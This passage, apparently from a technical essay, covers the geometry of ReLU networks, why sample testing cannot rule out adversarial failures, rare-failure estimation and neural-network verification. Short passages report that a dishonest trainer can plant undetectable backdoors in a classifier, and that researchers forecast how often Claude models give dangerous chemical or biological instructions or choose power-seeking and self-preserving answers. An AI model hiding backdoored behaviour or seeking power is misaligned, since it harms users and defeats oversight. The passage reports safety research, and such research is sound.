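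Hanin and Rolnick estimated the typical number of regions by following a straight line through the input space. A new region begins wherever a neuron switches on or off, which happens when its weighted sum crosses a threshold. A neuron can switch many times along a short line only if this sum swings up and down over a wide range, or if the threshold happens to fall within a narrow range where the sum makes many small swings. Both are unlikely with random weights of ordinary size. On average, each neuron therefore switches a constant number of times per unit of length, regardless of its layer, so the number of regions along the line grows in proportion to the number of neurons instead of exponentially with depth.

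Their second paper extends this to regions of full dimension. For a network with N neurons and d inputs, where N is at least d, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume in a sufficiently large cube is at most

(T × N)^d / d!

The constant T depends on how large the neurons' gradients are and how closely their thresholds cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula. The theorem requires random weights and thresholds with a smooth distribution. It does not cover networks that reuse weights, such as convolutional networks, although Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them.

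The proof does not guarantee that T stays moderate during training, so they tested this by experiment. They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions in flat two-dimensional slices through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, where N is the number of neurons, dipped slightly early in training and then recovered. They also gave networks tasks that should benefit from having many regions. One network with three layers of 32 neurons had to memorise random labels for random points on a plane. It started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, as the formula predicts. Training raised the count by no more than a small factor, even though Serra and colleagues' construction shows that a network of this shape can have at least 44 million regions. Randomising some of the digit labels also produced only slightly more regions along a line.

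These counts are good evidence for small networks, but only on lines and planes, partly because counting in more dimensions soon becomes too slow. Extending the results to 3,072 dimensions relies on the theorem and on a heuristic argument that deep and shallow networks with the same number of neurons should have similar averages.

Even if the step is sound, the typical number for an image network is still large. Adding one input dimension multiplies the bound by T × N/(d + 1), which is a large factor as long as neurons greatly outnumber inputs. This is because if each of two coordinates crosses about 100 switching surfaces, the plane has room for thousands of combinations, and every further coordinate multiplies that number again. With a single layer, the typical number equals the maximum, because random weights reach it. One layer of 10,000 neurons with random weights divides a 3,072-dimensional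 space into a number of regions with nearly 2,700 digits. "Surprisingly few", in the title of the second paper, means few compared with what depth makes possible.

### Counting the regions of a given network

Bounds and averages describe whole families of networks. Stargalla and colleagues prove that computing the number of regions in one particular network is hard in general. For a network with a single hidden layer, an efficient algorithm can decide whether there is more than one region, but counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions. A fast way to count them would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. They prove this by turning an arbitrary set of hyperplanes into a network whose regions are exactly the pieces between the hyperplanes, which mathematicians already knew were #P-hard to count.

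With two hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard. The proof starts from a logical formula in n true-or-false variables and builds a network with n inputs. Each assignment of true and false corresponds to a corner of the input cube, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network outputs zero everywhere except in a tiny cube around each corner that makes the formula true. If no corner does, the output is zero everywhere and there is only one region. An algorithm that could always detect whether such a network has a second region would therefore also solve the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true.

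Approximating the number of regions is also hard. Stargalla and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers that has at least 2^n + 1 regions if the formula has a solution and exactly one if it does not. An efficient method that always estimated the number of regions to within a factor smaller than 2^n + 1 could distinguish these cases, so no such method exists unless P = NP. For n = 100, this rules out any guarantee better than a factor of about 10^30. The proof covers the four definitions that depend on the network's function, but it does not establish whether the number of activation patterns is as hard to approximate.

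These are worst-case results, and the networks in the proofs are very different from trained ones. Stargalla and colleagues say that faster methods might exist for networks trained by gradient descent, particularly because these seem to have fewer regions. In practice, exact counts have been possible only for small networks. Serra and colleagues translated the network into a set of linear constraints with an on-off variable for each neuron, then used a solver to list every feasible combination. They tested this on digit classifiers with two hidden layers and 22 neurons in total, whereas most image networks have thousands or millions of neurons.

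### How many pieces the decision regions have

The number of linear regions sets an upper limit on the number of pieces in the decision regions but gives almost no information about the actual number. As *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains, a classifier divides each linear region further, according to which class has the highest score. The inputs with a given activation pattern form a convex set, and so do those among them that score highest for any one class. A ten-class network therefore has at most ten times as many decision pieces as activation patterns. But it may have only one. For example, adding a large enough constant to the "cat" score leaves the linear regions unchanged but makes the network label every image in the input cube "cat".

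Some theorems relate a network's architecture to the decision regions it can form. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, cite 2014 work by Bianchini and Scarselli that relates a network's depth to how complicated these regions can become. *Topological properties of basins of attraction* (2020) restates a theorem by Nguyen and colleagues about width. It shows that every decision region is in one piece if no layer is wider than the one before it, the weight matrices have full rank, and the neurons' response rises continuously from minus infinity to plus infinity. ReLUs do not meet the last condition because they never output a negative number.

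Grigsby and Lindsey, in *On Transversality of Bent Hyperplane Arrangements*, study ReLU networks that divide inputs into two classes by comparing one output with a threshold. If the input has at least two dimensions and no hidden layer has more neurons than the input has dimensions, each decision region is either empty or extends to infinity. For example, a network with two inputs and hidden layers of two neurons cannot label a disc "apple" and everything outside it "pear", whatever its weights. They also prove that a network with n inputs and a single hidden layer of n + 1 neurons can have at most one bounded piece in each decision region, for almost all weights and thresholds. So an architecture with a huge number of linear regions may still be unable to form a bounded decision region. However, these theorems concern the whole infinite input space, most of which lies outside the cube of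 possible images.

What trained networks do is an empirical question. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, tested whether two images with the same label can be joined by a path along which the label never changes. Their method first tries the straight line between the images and checks points along it. If the label changes somewhere, the method moves the midpoint to the nearest place it can find with the right label, then treats each half in the same way. They applied it to CaffeNet, a network for ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 pairs of points in each of three settings:

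- two photographs that the network gives the same label;
- a photograph and an adversarial example, made from a picture of something else, that the network gives the same label;
- a photograph and an image of random noise, altered until the network gives it the same label.

The method found a path within the region for every pair of photographs. A straight line between two photographs stayed in the region about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually fell outside it. The regions are therefore connected but not convex.

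In the second setting, Fawzi and colleagues' paths connect adversarial examples to ordinary photographs of the class whose label they receive. An altered picture of a dog that the network labels a cat appears to be in the same region as photographs of real cats, and that region extends close to the original dog picture. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets", which might suggest small, isolated regions of the wrong label.

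Later experiments gave consistent results. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examined every pair of correctly classified ships in a test set. For 89% of the pairs, the straight line between the two ships stayed in the "ship" region, and chains of such lines connected the remaining pairs. The paper concludes that the region is star-shaped, but a star-shaped region must have a single point from which straight lines inside it reach every other point, and the chains show only that the ships are connected. Gu (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, also found a path in every case studied.

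A connected region may still have a hole, like a ring. Swaminathan and Akgün looked for holes by joining four images of one class in a loop and trying to stretch a surface across it without leaving the class. Where the label changed, they divided the surface into smaller patches and moved the offending points back into the region. They filled all 6,000 loops they tested, 1,000 in each of six ImageNet networks, at a resolution equivalent to half a colour step per pixel. As a check, they ran the method on an artificial region with a known hole, and it failed to fill loops around the hole when the hole was at least as large as the resolution. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the method filled all 2,000 loops. For networks with random weights, whose scores they had to adjust to get a variety of labels, it filled only 877 of 1,520 within the same limits.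 The difference suggests that training makes the regions simpler, though the adjustment may explain some of it.

All of this evidence comes from samples. The researchers checked labels only at points along paths and surfaces, so a thin enough strip of another class could pass between those points. They also started from photographs, altered images or noise, so they would have missed any isolated piece that contained none of these starting points. The experiments support the claim that each class has one large region containing nearly all the photographs with its label, but nobody has shown that the region contains every input with that label.

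*Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) counts the connected pieces of the decision regions in low-dimensional parts of the input space, where counting is feasible. It reports that the count correlates with the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's average performance on training data and on new data, and so does not measure worst-case performance.

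### The shape of the boundary

The position and shape of the boundary matter more for adversarial examples than the number of regions, because connected regions can lie very close to images of other classes. Fawzi and colleagues measured how the boundary curves near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two convolutional networks. At the point nearest each image, the boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. For one of the networks, they showed that the boundary also curved strongly in these few directions near images they had not used to find them.

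They then took the 200 directions with the strongest shared curvature and measured how much of a perturbation's length lay within them. For a random perturbation the share is about 25%, as expected for 200 out of 3,072 dimensions. For adversarial perturbations it was 64% and 60% in the two networks, and for the difference between two photographs it was only about 10%. One of the networks was also much more sensitive to noise within these directions than to noise of the same size outside them. This helps to explain how a network can give the same label to every point on the line between two photographs, yet change the label after a tiny step in another direction.

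Another approach is to measure the area of the decision boundary, or its equivalent in high dimensions. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, sample points in a chosen part of the input space and use a fast attack to estimate what share of them lies within a small distance of the boundary. If that distance is small enough, the share is proportional to the boundary's area. Convolutional networks with less boundary area had higher accuracy on several image tasks, but in fully connected networks the relation varied from task to task. The estimates may be too low because the attack can miss a nearby boundary, but the method works in thousands of dimensions, where counting regions does not.

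### What the number of regions implies

The linear classifiers that Szegedy and Goodfellow attacked were vulnerable even though they have only one linear region. Having many regions doesn't by itself make a network vulnerable. Suppose a two-class network is robust at some budget, and its score stays at least 0.01 away from zero for every image within that budget of a test image. For each of the 3,072 input coordinates, we could add to the score a zigzag with 1,024 teeth, shallow enough that all the zigzags together never change the score by more than 0.001. The network would then have at least 1,024 to the power 3,072 linear regions, but every test image would still be as robust at that budget as before.

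Hanin and Rolnick suggest a looser connection. Two inputs closer together than the typical distance to the edge of a linear region probably lie in the same region, which they argue makes the network unlikely to classify them differently. In their digit networks, the typical distance to an edge stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N during training, where N is the number of neurons. For a network with 192 neurons, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. On the same dataset, Gilmer and colleagues' convolutional network had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The networks differ, and perhaps the scaling of the images does too, but a gap this wide suggests that an adversarial change usually crosses a great many linear regions, so the distance to the first edge is a poor guide to the distance to an error.

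The number of linear regions determines how much computation it takes to examine them one at a time. In this respect, premise 3 holds for typical networks as well as extreme ones, at least when the inputs are images, because even the counts that Hanin and Rolnick call surprisingly few are far too large for any computer to list the regions. The number of cases grows in the same way for exact verification methods that consider each neuron's on and off states separately.

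But some questions about a network can be answered efficiently even when it has a huge number of regions. Stargalla and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can decide whether two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, although each may have 2^100 regions or more. The algorithm compares the neurons' hyperplanes instead of checking each region. With two hidden layers, the same question becomes as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. Croce and colleagues point out that exact robust accuracy is NP-hard to compute, and this is true even for networks with one hidden layer. Premise 3 therefore rules out inspecting every region one by one, but a proof might still be able to deal with many regions at once.

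## What testing on a sample of inputs can and cannot show

Designers test a network on a sample of inputs because nobody can inspect its linear regions one at a time. Premise 4 of the argument is that the results place no constraint on how the network behaves on untested inputs. On a strict reading, this means only that nothing about those inputs follows logically from the results. On a broader reading, it also means that the results give no basis for estimating how often the network fails.

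### What a clean run of tests establishes

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from some distribution and the network gets all of them right. If its true failure rate on that distribution is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. A network with a failure rate above about 0.0003 would pass 10,000 such tests less than 5% of the time, so a tester who sees no failures in 10,000 inputs can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.0003. For other large values of n, the limit is about 3/n.

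This holds whatever the network's input dimension, its number of regions, or the pattern its failing inputs form, because each random test hits a failing input with probability p. A similar calculation works when some tests fail. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined got 522 of 10,000 test photographs wrong. If those photographs are a random sample, its error rate on photographs of that kind is between about 4.8% and 5.7%, again with 95% confidence.

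However, the tests have to be ones that were not used to adjust the network. If a designer keeps adjusting a network until it passes a fixed set of tests, passing them is weak evidence about the failure rate, because the designer would have continued until the network passed.

A failure rate of 0.0003 also means 300,000 failures in a billion uses. A tester would need three billion tests without a failure to lower the limit to one failure per billion uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

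Some rare failures may be acceptable. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso argue that correctness for neural networks should be probabilistic. Because training is partly random, they think a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every input, and they suggest that a network that is fragile only at very unlikely inputs might reasonably count as robust. That seems right for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it is much less convincing when a single failure could be a disaster or when someone can choose the inputs.

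### When the inputs change

The limit of 0.0003 applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. If every input is at most ten times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate can be at most ten times as high, which raises the limit to 0.003. For inputs that could never have come up in testing, the tests put no limit on the failure rate. If such inputs make up 1% of those in use and the rest follow the test distribution, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.03%. More tests from the same distribution could reduce only the 0.03% that comes from the other inputs.

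An attacker can completely change the distribution of inputs. Someone who knows a single failing input can submit it repeatedly, and the network will fail every time, even if a random test would find that input only once in a trillion tries. This is why the CIFAR-10 network can have an error rate of about 5% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

A tester could try to sample from the inputs that attackers are likely to use. This works as long as attackers behave as they did when the tester collected the sample, but they may adapt their queries to the model, as Jones and colleagues note.

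### Random tests around one input

A tester can estimate how robust a network is near a particular image by adding random noise to the image many times and checking the label each time. If 2,000 noisy copies all keep their label, then with 95% confidence less than 0.15% of the sampled region has a different label. But because of concentration of measure, even a tiny share of that region can include points very close to the image.

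Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, work out how little such tests reveal. Suppose the boundary near the image is flat and lies at a distance ε, and the tester picks points uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the image. (Here ε is the distance to the boundary and δ the noise radius, not the perturbation budget and the perturbation.) The probability that a random point falls on the far side of the boundary is at most

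½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)

The bound comes from the volume of the cap, which is the part of the noise ball beyond the boundary. Every point in the cap lies within √(δ² − ε²) of the boundary point closest to the image, so the cap fits inside half of a smaller ball with that radius. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so dividing the volume of the half-ball by that of the noise ball gives the formula.

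For a CIFAR-10 image and random noise five times as long as the distance to the boundary, the bound on the probability of crossing is ½ × 0.96^1536, or about 3 × 10^-28. A computer that tried a billion random changes a second would need more than 100 billion years, on average, to find one that crossed the boundary. An attacker who knew the right direction could cross it with a single change about a fifth as long as the noise.

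They also tested trained networks by splitting CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class tasks, such as telling aeroplanes from cats, and training a convolutional network for each. Their attack computed the gradient once, then tried 256 step lengths in that direction, up to an L2 length of 5, and recorded the shortest that changed the label. In the median of nine representative tasks, the attack changed the label of about 90% of the test images that the network had classified correctly. Across all 45 tasks, the share ranged from 70% to nearly 100%.

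For each image that the attack had changed successfully, they then tried 2,000 random changes from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack's length. The medians for the share of these images that at least one random change flipped were:

| Radius of the noise, as a multiple of the attack's length | Images flipped by at least one of 2,000 random changes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17% |
| 5 | 2.57% |
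| 10 | 40.57% |

Random testing therefore missed nearly all of the vulnerable images, even with noise five times as long as a known successful attack. But 2.57% is still far higher than the flat-boundary formula implies. If each attempt has at most a 3 × 10^-28 chance of success, 2,000 attempts should succeed on at most about one image in 10^24.

One explanation is that the attacks were longer than necessary. The attack followed a single direction, so its length is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, as Sutton and colleagues note. If the boundary is flat in 3,072 dimensions, there is an even chance that at least one of 2,000 random changes crosses it when the noise radius is about 16 times the true distance. The result would be explained if the attack had overstated the distance by slightly more than a factor of three for a few per cent of the images.

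The boundary may also curve towards the image. Suppose it rises by one unit for every five units of sideways distance, in all directions. A random change five times as long as the shortest attack moves almost entirely sideways. At that distance the boundary has risen to the level of the image, so the change has a good chance of crossing it. Fawzi and colleagues found strong curvature in only a small share of directions, which should make this effect weaker in real networks. The experiment does not show how much each explanation contributes.

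Dimension also seems to matter, as the theorem predicts. Sutton and colleagues ran the same test on two networks for ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 coordinates. The attack succeeded on 94% and 97% of images, but random changes ten times as long changed the classification of only 2.5% and 1.4% of these, compared with about 41% for CIFAR-10. The networks and the numbers of classes also differ, so the gap may not be due to dimension alone.

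A small safety margin can make errors harder to find by random testing. Sutton and colleagues prove this for two classes that fill the two halves of a d-dimensional ball. If the halves touch, most points lie within about 1/√d of the boundary. Random noise moves points towards or away from the boundary by a similar distance, so some random changes cross it however large d becomes. If a fixed gap separates the halves, the share of random changes that cross the boundary falls exponentially with d. A network whose boundary lies slightly away from every image can therefore pass any realistic number of random tests and still fail under a deliberately chosen change slightly larger than that distance.

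Training on images with random noise did not solve the problem in their CIFAR-10 experiments. It made the networks little harder to attack and much less accurate. (Randomized smoothing also uses random noise, but to build a different classifier that comes with a certificate.)

### The cost of covering the space

A tester might instead place tests systematically, so that every possible input lies close to one of them. The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 allows each coordinate to change by up to 8/255, so a test could cover a cube that extends that far from it in every coordinate. The whole input space is a cube with sides about 16 times as long, in 3,072 dimensions, so covering it would take 16^3072 tests, or about 10^3,699. The 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set are a negligible fraction of that number.

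A tester could skip most of these cubes because they contain only noise. But even if photographs of one class vary in only about 20 independent ways, as Salvatore and colleagues estimated, testing 16 steps in each of those directions would still take 16^20 tests, or about 10^24. The tester would also need a way to describe those directions, and the tests would miss images that don't lie exactly on the surface formed by photographs, which an attacker can use.

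Testing a sample of inputs, however large, establishes nothing about the inputs between them without some assumption about how fast the network's output can change. One such assumption is a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. With that limit, a single test can show that the predicted class stays the same throughout a ball around the tested input. The ball's radius depends on how far the highest class score leads the runner-up. But the test measures only that lead, so the tester has to prove the limit in some other way.

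The ball that a test covers cannot be large, because it cannot contain a known error. In the two-class CIFAR-10 tasks, successful attacks on test images had an average length between 0.35 and 1.47, depending on the task. If every test covered a ball of radius 1, covering the input cube would still take more than 10^3,465 tests, because a ball of that size has almost no volume in 3,072 dimensions. A smoother network would need fewer tests, but any network that can tell one photograph from another would still need too many to run.

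Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, make a looser assumption about how inputs are related. They began by trying to limit a network's error separately in each activation region, using only the training examples that fall in that region. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, if a region contains N examples, its true error rate exceeds the observed one by at most

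√( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the accepted chance of being wrong. For δ = 5%, this margin is 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 43 points with ten. With no examples it is infinite. In deep networks, test inputs overwhelmingly fall in regions that contain no training examples, so the formula gives no information about them.

Ji and colleagues therefore supplement the evidence from each region with evidence from regions that have similar activation patterns, reasoning that neighbouring regions share most of their weights. Their revised bound is finite everywhere, and it is lower for regions with many correctly classified examples nearby. When they used it to discard the least reliable test images, accuracy on the rest rose by up to 20 percentage points, so neighbouring regions do provide useful evidence about one another. But the researchers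 chose how much weight to give this evidence by checking what worked on a separate set of images, and they acknowledge that using it introduces a bias. The method ranks inputs by how far to trust the network on them, but it does not guarantee that any particular input is labelled correctly.

### Networks that agree on every test

The strict reading of premise 4 is true, and a simple construction proves it. Take any network that has passed a finite set of tests, and choose an untested input c. Let r be smaller than the distance from c to the nearest test input, this time adding up the absolute differences over all coordinates. Then define

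b(x) = max(0, r − |x₁ − c₁| − |x₂ − c₂| − … − |x_d − c_d|)

This function is zero at every test input and equals r at c. ReLU neurons can compute it exactly, using two for each absolute value and one for the outer maximum, which comes to 6,145 for a CIFAR-10 image. Adding a large enough multiple of b to the "cat" score produces a second network that gives the same scores as the first on every test input but labels c a cat. If c is a photograph of a truck that the first network labels correctly, the second mislabels it, and those tests cannot distinguish the two networks.

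More tests do not change this, since there is always a smaller r unless the tests include every possible input. If the tests were a random sample, the 3/n limit still applies, because the altered region is either too improbable to affect the failure rate much or probable enough that a random test would likely have hit it.

A function can pass every test and still have spikes at untested points, but this is weak evidence that a trained network is like that, because training favours certain functions over others. Gradient flow tends towards small weights, and Hanin and Rolnick found that trained networks have far fewer regions than they could. If training could produce any function that fits the data, success on the training images would be no reason to expect success on new photographs, yet standard networks classify about 95% of them correctly. Arguing from the existence of such a function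 would also imply that testing shows nothing about ordinary software, but engineers routinely rely on such tests.

This is a good reply to anyone who takes the construction as a description of real networks, but it does not restore the guarantee. For that, the tester would need to know that training favours functions that behave well between the tests, and both adversarial examples and Vardi and colleagues' theorem are evidence that it often does not. The standard CIFAR-10 network and the robust one by Peng and colleagues have nearly the same accuracy on unaltered photographs, so no one could tell from those figures alone how differently the two behave on inputs close to those photographs.

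The objection also assumes that whoever trained the network was honest. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide behaviour in a classifier so that no efficient test of its outputs will detect it.

### Search against sampling

Attacks are far better than random sampling at finding errors near an image. Sutton and colleagues' attack needed one gradient and 256 evaluations of the network for each CIFAR-10 image, and it usually found an error that 2,000 random changes to the image missed.

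A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) write in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* that a failed attack "says nothing about the property". The 3/n limit applies to a clean run of random tests because the tester knows how likely each input was to come up. Attacks have no comparable formula, since nobody knows how likely an attack was to find an error if one existed.

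Published robust accuracies are uncertain in two ways. Peng and colleagues' figure of 71.07% comes from attacks on 10,000 test images, so the error from sampling images is less than one percentage point in either direction. The size of the error from imperfect attacks is unknown, and that error can only make the figure too high.

This error has sometimes been very large. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined a group of recently published defences and found that most made gradients hard to follow without moving the boundary away from the images. The original attacks had therefore missed errors that attacks adapted to each defence could find. Reassessments in 2025 and 2026 have also broken defences that looked strong in their first evaluations.

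Search can also find failures that hardly matter. Jones and colleagues warn that an optimised search may find an input too rare to occur in practice, while missing common failures because it looked among the wrong kinds of input or got stuck. A failure on an input that no ordinary user would type hardly matters if only ordinary users have access, but attackers with access may try that input first. A designer whose system faces both ordinary users and attackers needs to search as well as sample, because neither method can replace the other.

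### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some failures occur in ordinary use, without an attacker, but only once in millions or billions of queries. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton, uses the term "low probability estimation" for measuring how likely such failures are. Given a model M, a distribution of inputs and a rule C that returns 1 for an unwanted output and 0 otherwise, the aim is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for an input x drawn at random from that distribution. If this probability is far below 1/n, n random tests will almost always find no unwanted outputs, so they cannot show whether it is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

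To do better, a tester needs more information from each test than a pass or a fail. One option is to record how close the network came to failing. Suppose a score rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure, and the tester marks nine levels of it, the last of which is failure itself. If one input in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the probability of failure is 10^-9, but the tester never has to measure a probability smaller than one in ten. Engineers call this importance splitting and used it to study the reliability of physical structures before anyone applied it to neural networks.

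Tit and colleagues apply a version of it to random noise around an image. The score is the highest wrong class's score minus the correct class's, so it is positive when the network makes an error. The procedure is:

1. Create N noisy copies of the image and compute their scores.
2. Find the copy with the lowest score, note that score as the current level, and delete the copy.
3. Duplicate one of the remaining copies and alter it at random about 50 times, keeping only the alterations that leave its score above the level.
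4. Repeat from step 2 until every copy is an error or the procedure reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Each round removes roughly a 1/N share of the remaining probability, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of 1/p rather than with 1/p. With two copies, the procedure needs at most 64 rounds, or about 3,200 evaluations of the network, to decide whether the failure probability is below 10^-10. The chance of wrongly passing a network with a higher failure probability is at most 1%. Ordinary sampling would need 46 billion tests without a failure for the same confidence.

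The guarantee depends on step 3 producing what is effectively a fresh random copy from above the current level. Tit and colleagues prove that this becomes true as the number of alterations grows, but 50 may not be enough for a given network. If the errors lie in a part of the noise region that is hard to reach from the surviving copies in small steps, the procedure may miss them, much as an attack would.

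Testing on a sample of inputs also cannot distinguish a failure probability of zero from one that is too small to measure. Suppose noise is drawn uniformly from a ball with a radius of 0.5, the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, and a flat boundary is 0.4 away from the input. Sutton and colleagues' formula then gives a failure probability below 10^-681. The network would pass a test with a threshold of 10^-30, the strictest that Tit and colleagues tabulate, even though an attacker could change the label within the budget.

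*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses splitting to estimate the probability, down to 10^-9, that a language model gives its highest score to a particular word or word fragment. It also proposes a way to grade such estimates, because underestimates can hide real failures and overestimates can waste an auditor's time.

Another approach is to calculate the failure probability from the network's weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies theoretical problems in AI alignment, wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic outputs this way because sampling is extremely slow when they are rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once. Each condition has a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent,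 so the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-18. About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18 samples.

The example also shows how much the estimated probability depends on the analysis of the network. If the three conditions always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher, but sampling each condition separately would not reveal the difference. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation of its structure that lets an algorithm estimate average outputs at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The explanation would be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's description. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. The explanation need not make sense to a person, and the principle in its basic form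 does not include a method for finding it.

ARC has since beaten sampling in a restricted case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its algorithm starts with the means and correlations of the input coordinates and calculates how each layer's weights and ReLUs change these statistics, without running any inputs through the network. It adds more complex statistics when it needs greater accuracy. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had a mean squared error roughly 10 to 100 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation.

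The algorithm's advantage over sampling is clearest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that one of an untrained network's values exceeded 3, using the computation needed to run 5,695 samples. For probabilities around two in a million, sampling with that much computation nearly always gives an estimate of zero, while the algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the true value. But the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers, and the algorithm has no good guarantees for trained networks. It also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, which nobody has for photographs or for the questions people ask a language model.

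Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the tests they can afford. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer many times and a harmful one occasionally. They call the chance of the unwanted answer the query's elicitation probability. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one unwanted answer is

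1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. In practice, a few queries with unusually high failure probabilities often account for much of the risk, so a forecast based on a test sample has to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

To do this, they convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. According to extreme value theory, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should decrease roughly linearly as the score rises, among the highest scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to estimate, for example, the score that only one query in 100,000 would exceed.

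They tested the forecasts on Claude models made by Anthropic, which employed most of the researchers. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions, and the researchers measured how likely the tested model was to give a specific harmful answer to each query. When they used 900 queries to forecast this probability for the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the numbers of queries they tried, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also had some success forecasting how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions.

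A tenfold error is large by ordinary standards, but it is much smaller than the difference between 10^-10 and 10^-20, which a test run with no failures cannot detect. The forecasts rest on only ten points, so they can change with the particular queries in the test set. They also assume that queries in use will come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes. They checked their forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times as large as the test set, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean generating a billion queries.

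## Proving behaviour over a region instead of sampling it

Sampling leaves untested inputs between the tested ones, and only a proof can cover them all. A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property that the network's outputs should have. It must either prove the property for every input in the set or return a counterexample, an input in the set for which the property fails. For robustness, the set is usually every input within the perturbation budget of one test image, and the property is that the correct class gets the highest score.

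Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but proofs are harder to find. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which settle every case given enough time, from conservative methods, which sometimes fail to prove a property that holds.

### Bounds and case-splitting

The small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2, is required never to output a value below −0.5. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, so the property holds. Nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of input variables, so a verifier has to work with ranges of values instead.

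The simplest way is to pass intervals through the network. If x is between 0 and 2, so is ReLU(x). The second neuron receives a value between −1 and 1, so it outputs something between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove the property. An output of −1 would need the first neuron to output 0, which happens only at x = 0, and the second to output 1, which happens only at x = 2. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons having the same input.

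Splitting the inputs at x = 1 solves the problem. Between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and f is between 0 and 1. Between 1 and 2, the first neuron outputs at least 1 and the second at most 1, so f is at least 0. Together, the two cases prove that f is never below −0.5. The intervals still allow values up to 2 in the second case, but both neurons are on, so f is exactly x − (x − 1) = 1.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies on or below the line (z + 1)/2 and on or above the line z. With z = x − 1, the second neuron's output is therefore at most x/2 and at least x − 1. The first neuron's output is x, so f is at least x − x/2, which is never negative, and at most x − (x − 1) = 1. One pass has given the true range, 0 to 1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026)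 describes how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, passes linear bounds of this kind through a network, tightens them with gradient steps, and splits neurons into on and off cases where the bounds are still too loose.

How loose the bounds are depends on how the network computes its function. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) has the same output as f for every x, but plain intervals give its exact range, 0 to 1, without a split. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports theorems showing more generally that, for a given network, there is another that computes nearly the same function and that intervals can verify, although the construction may make it exponentially large. By contrast, one set of problems in the 2026 competition comes from Relusplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes.

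### How many cases a proof may need

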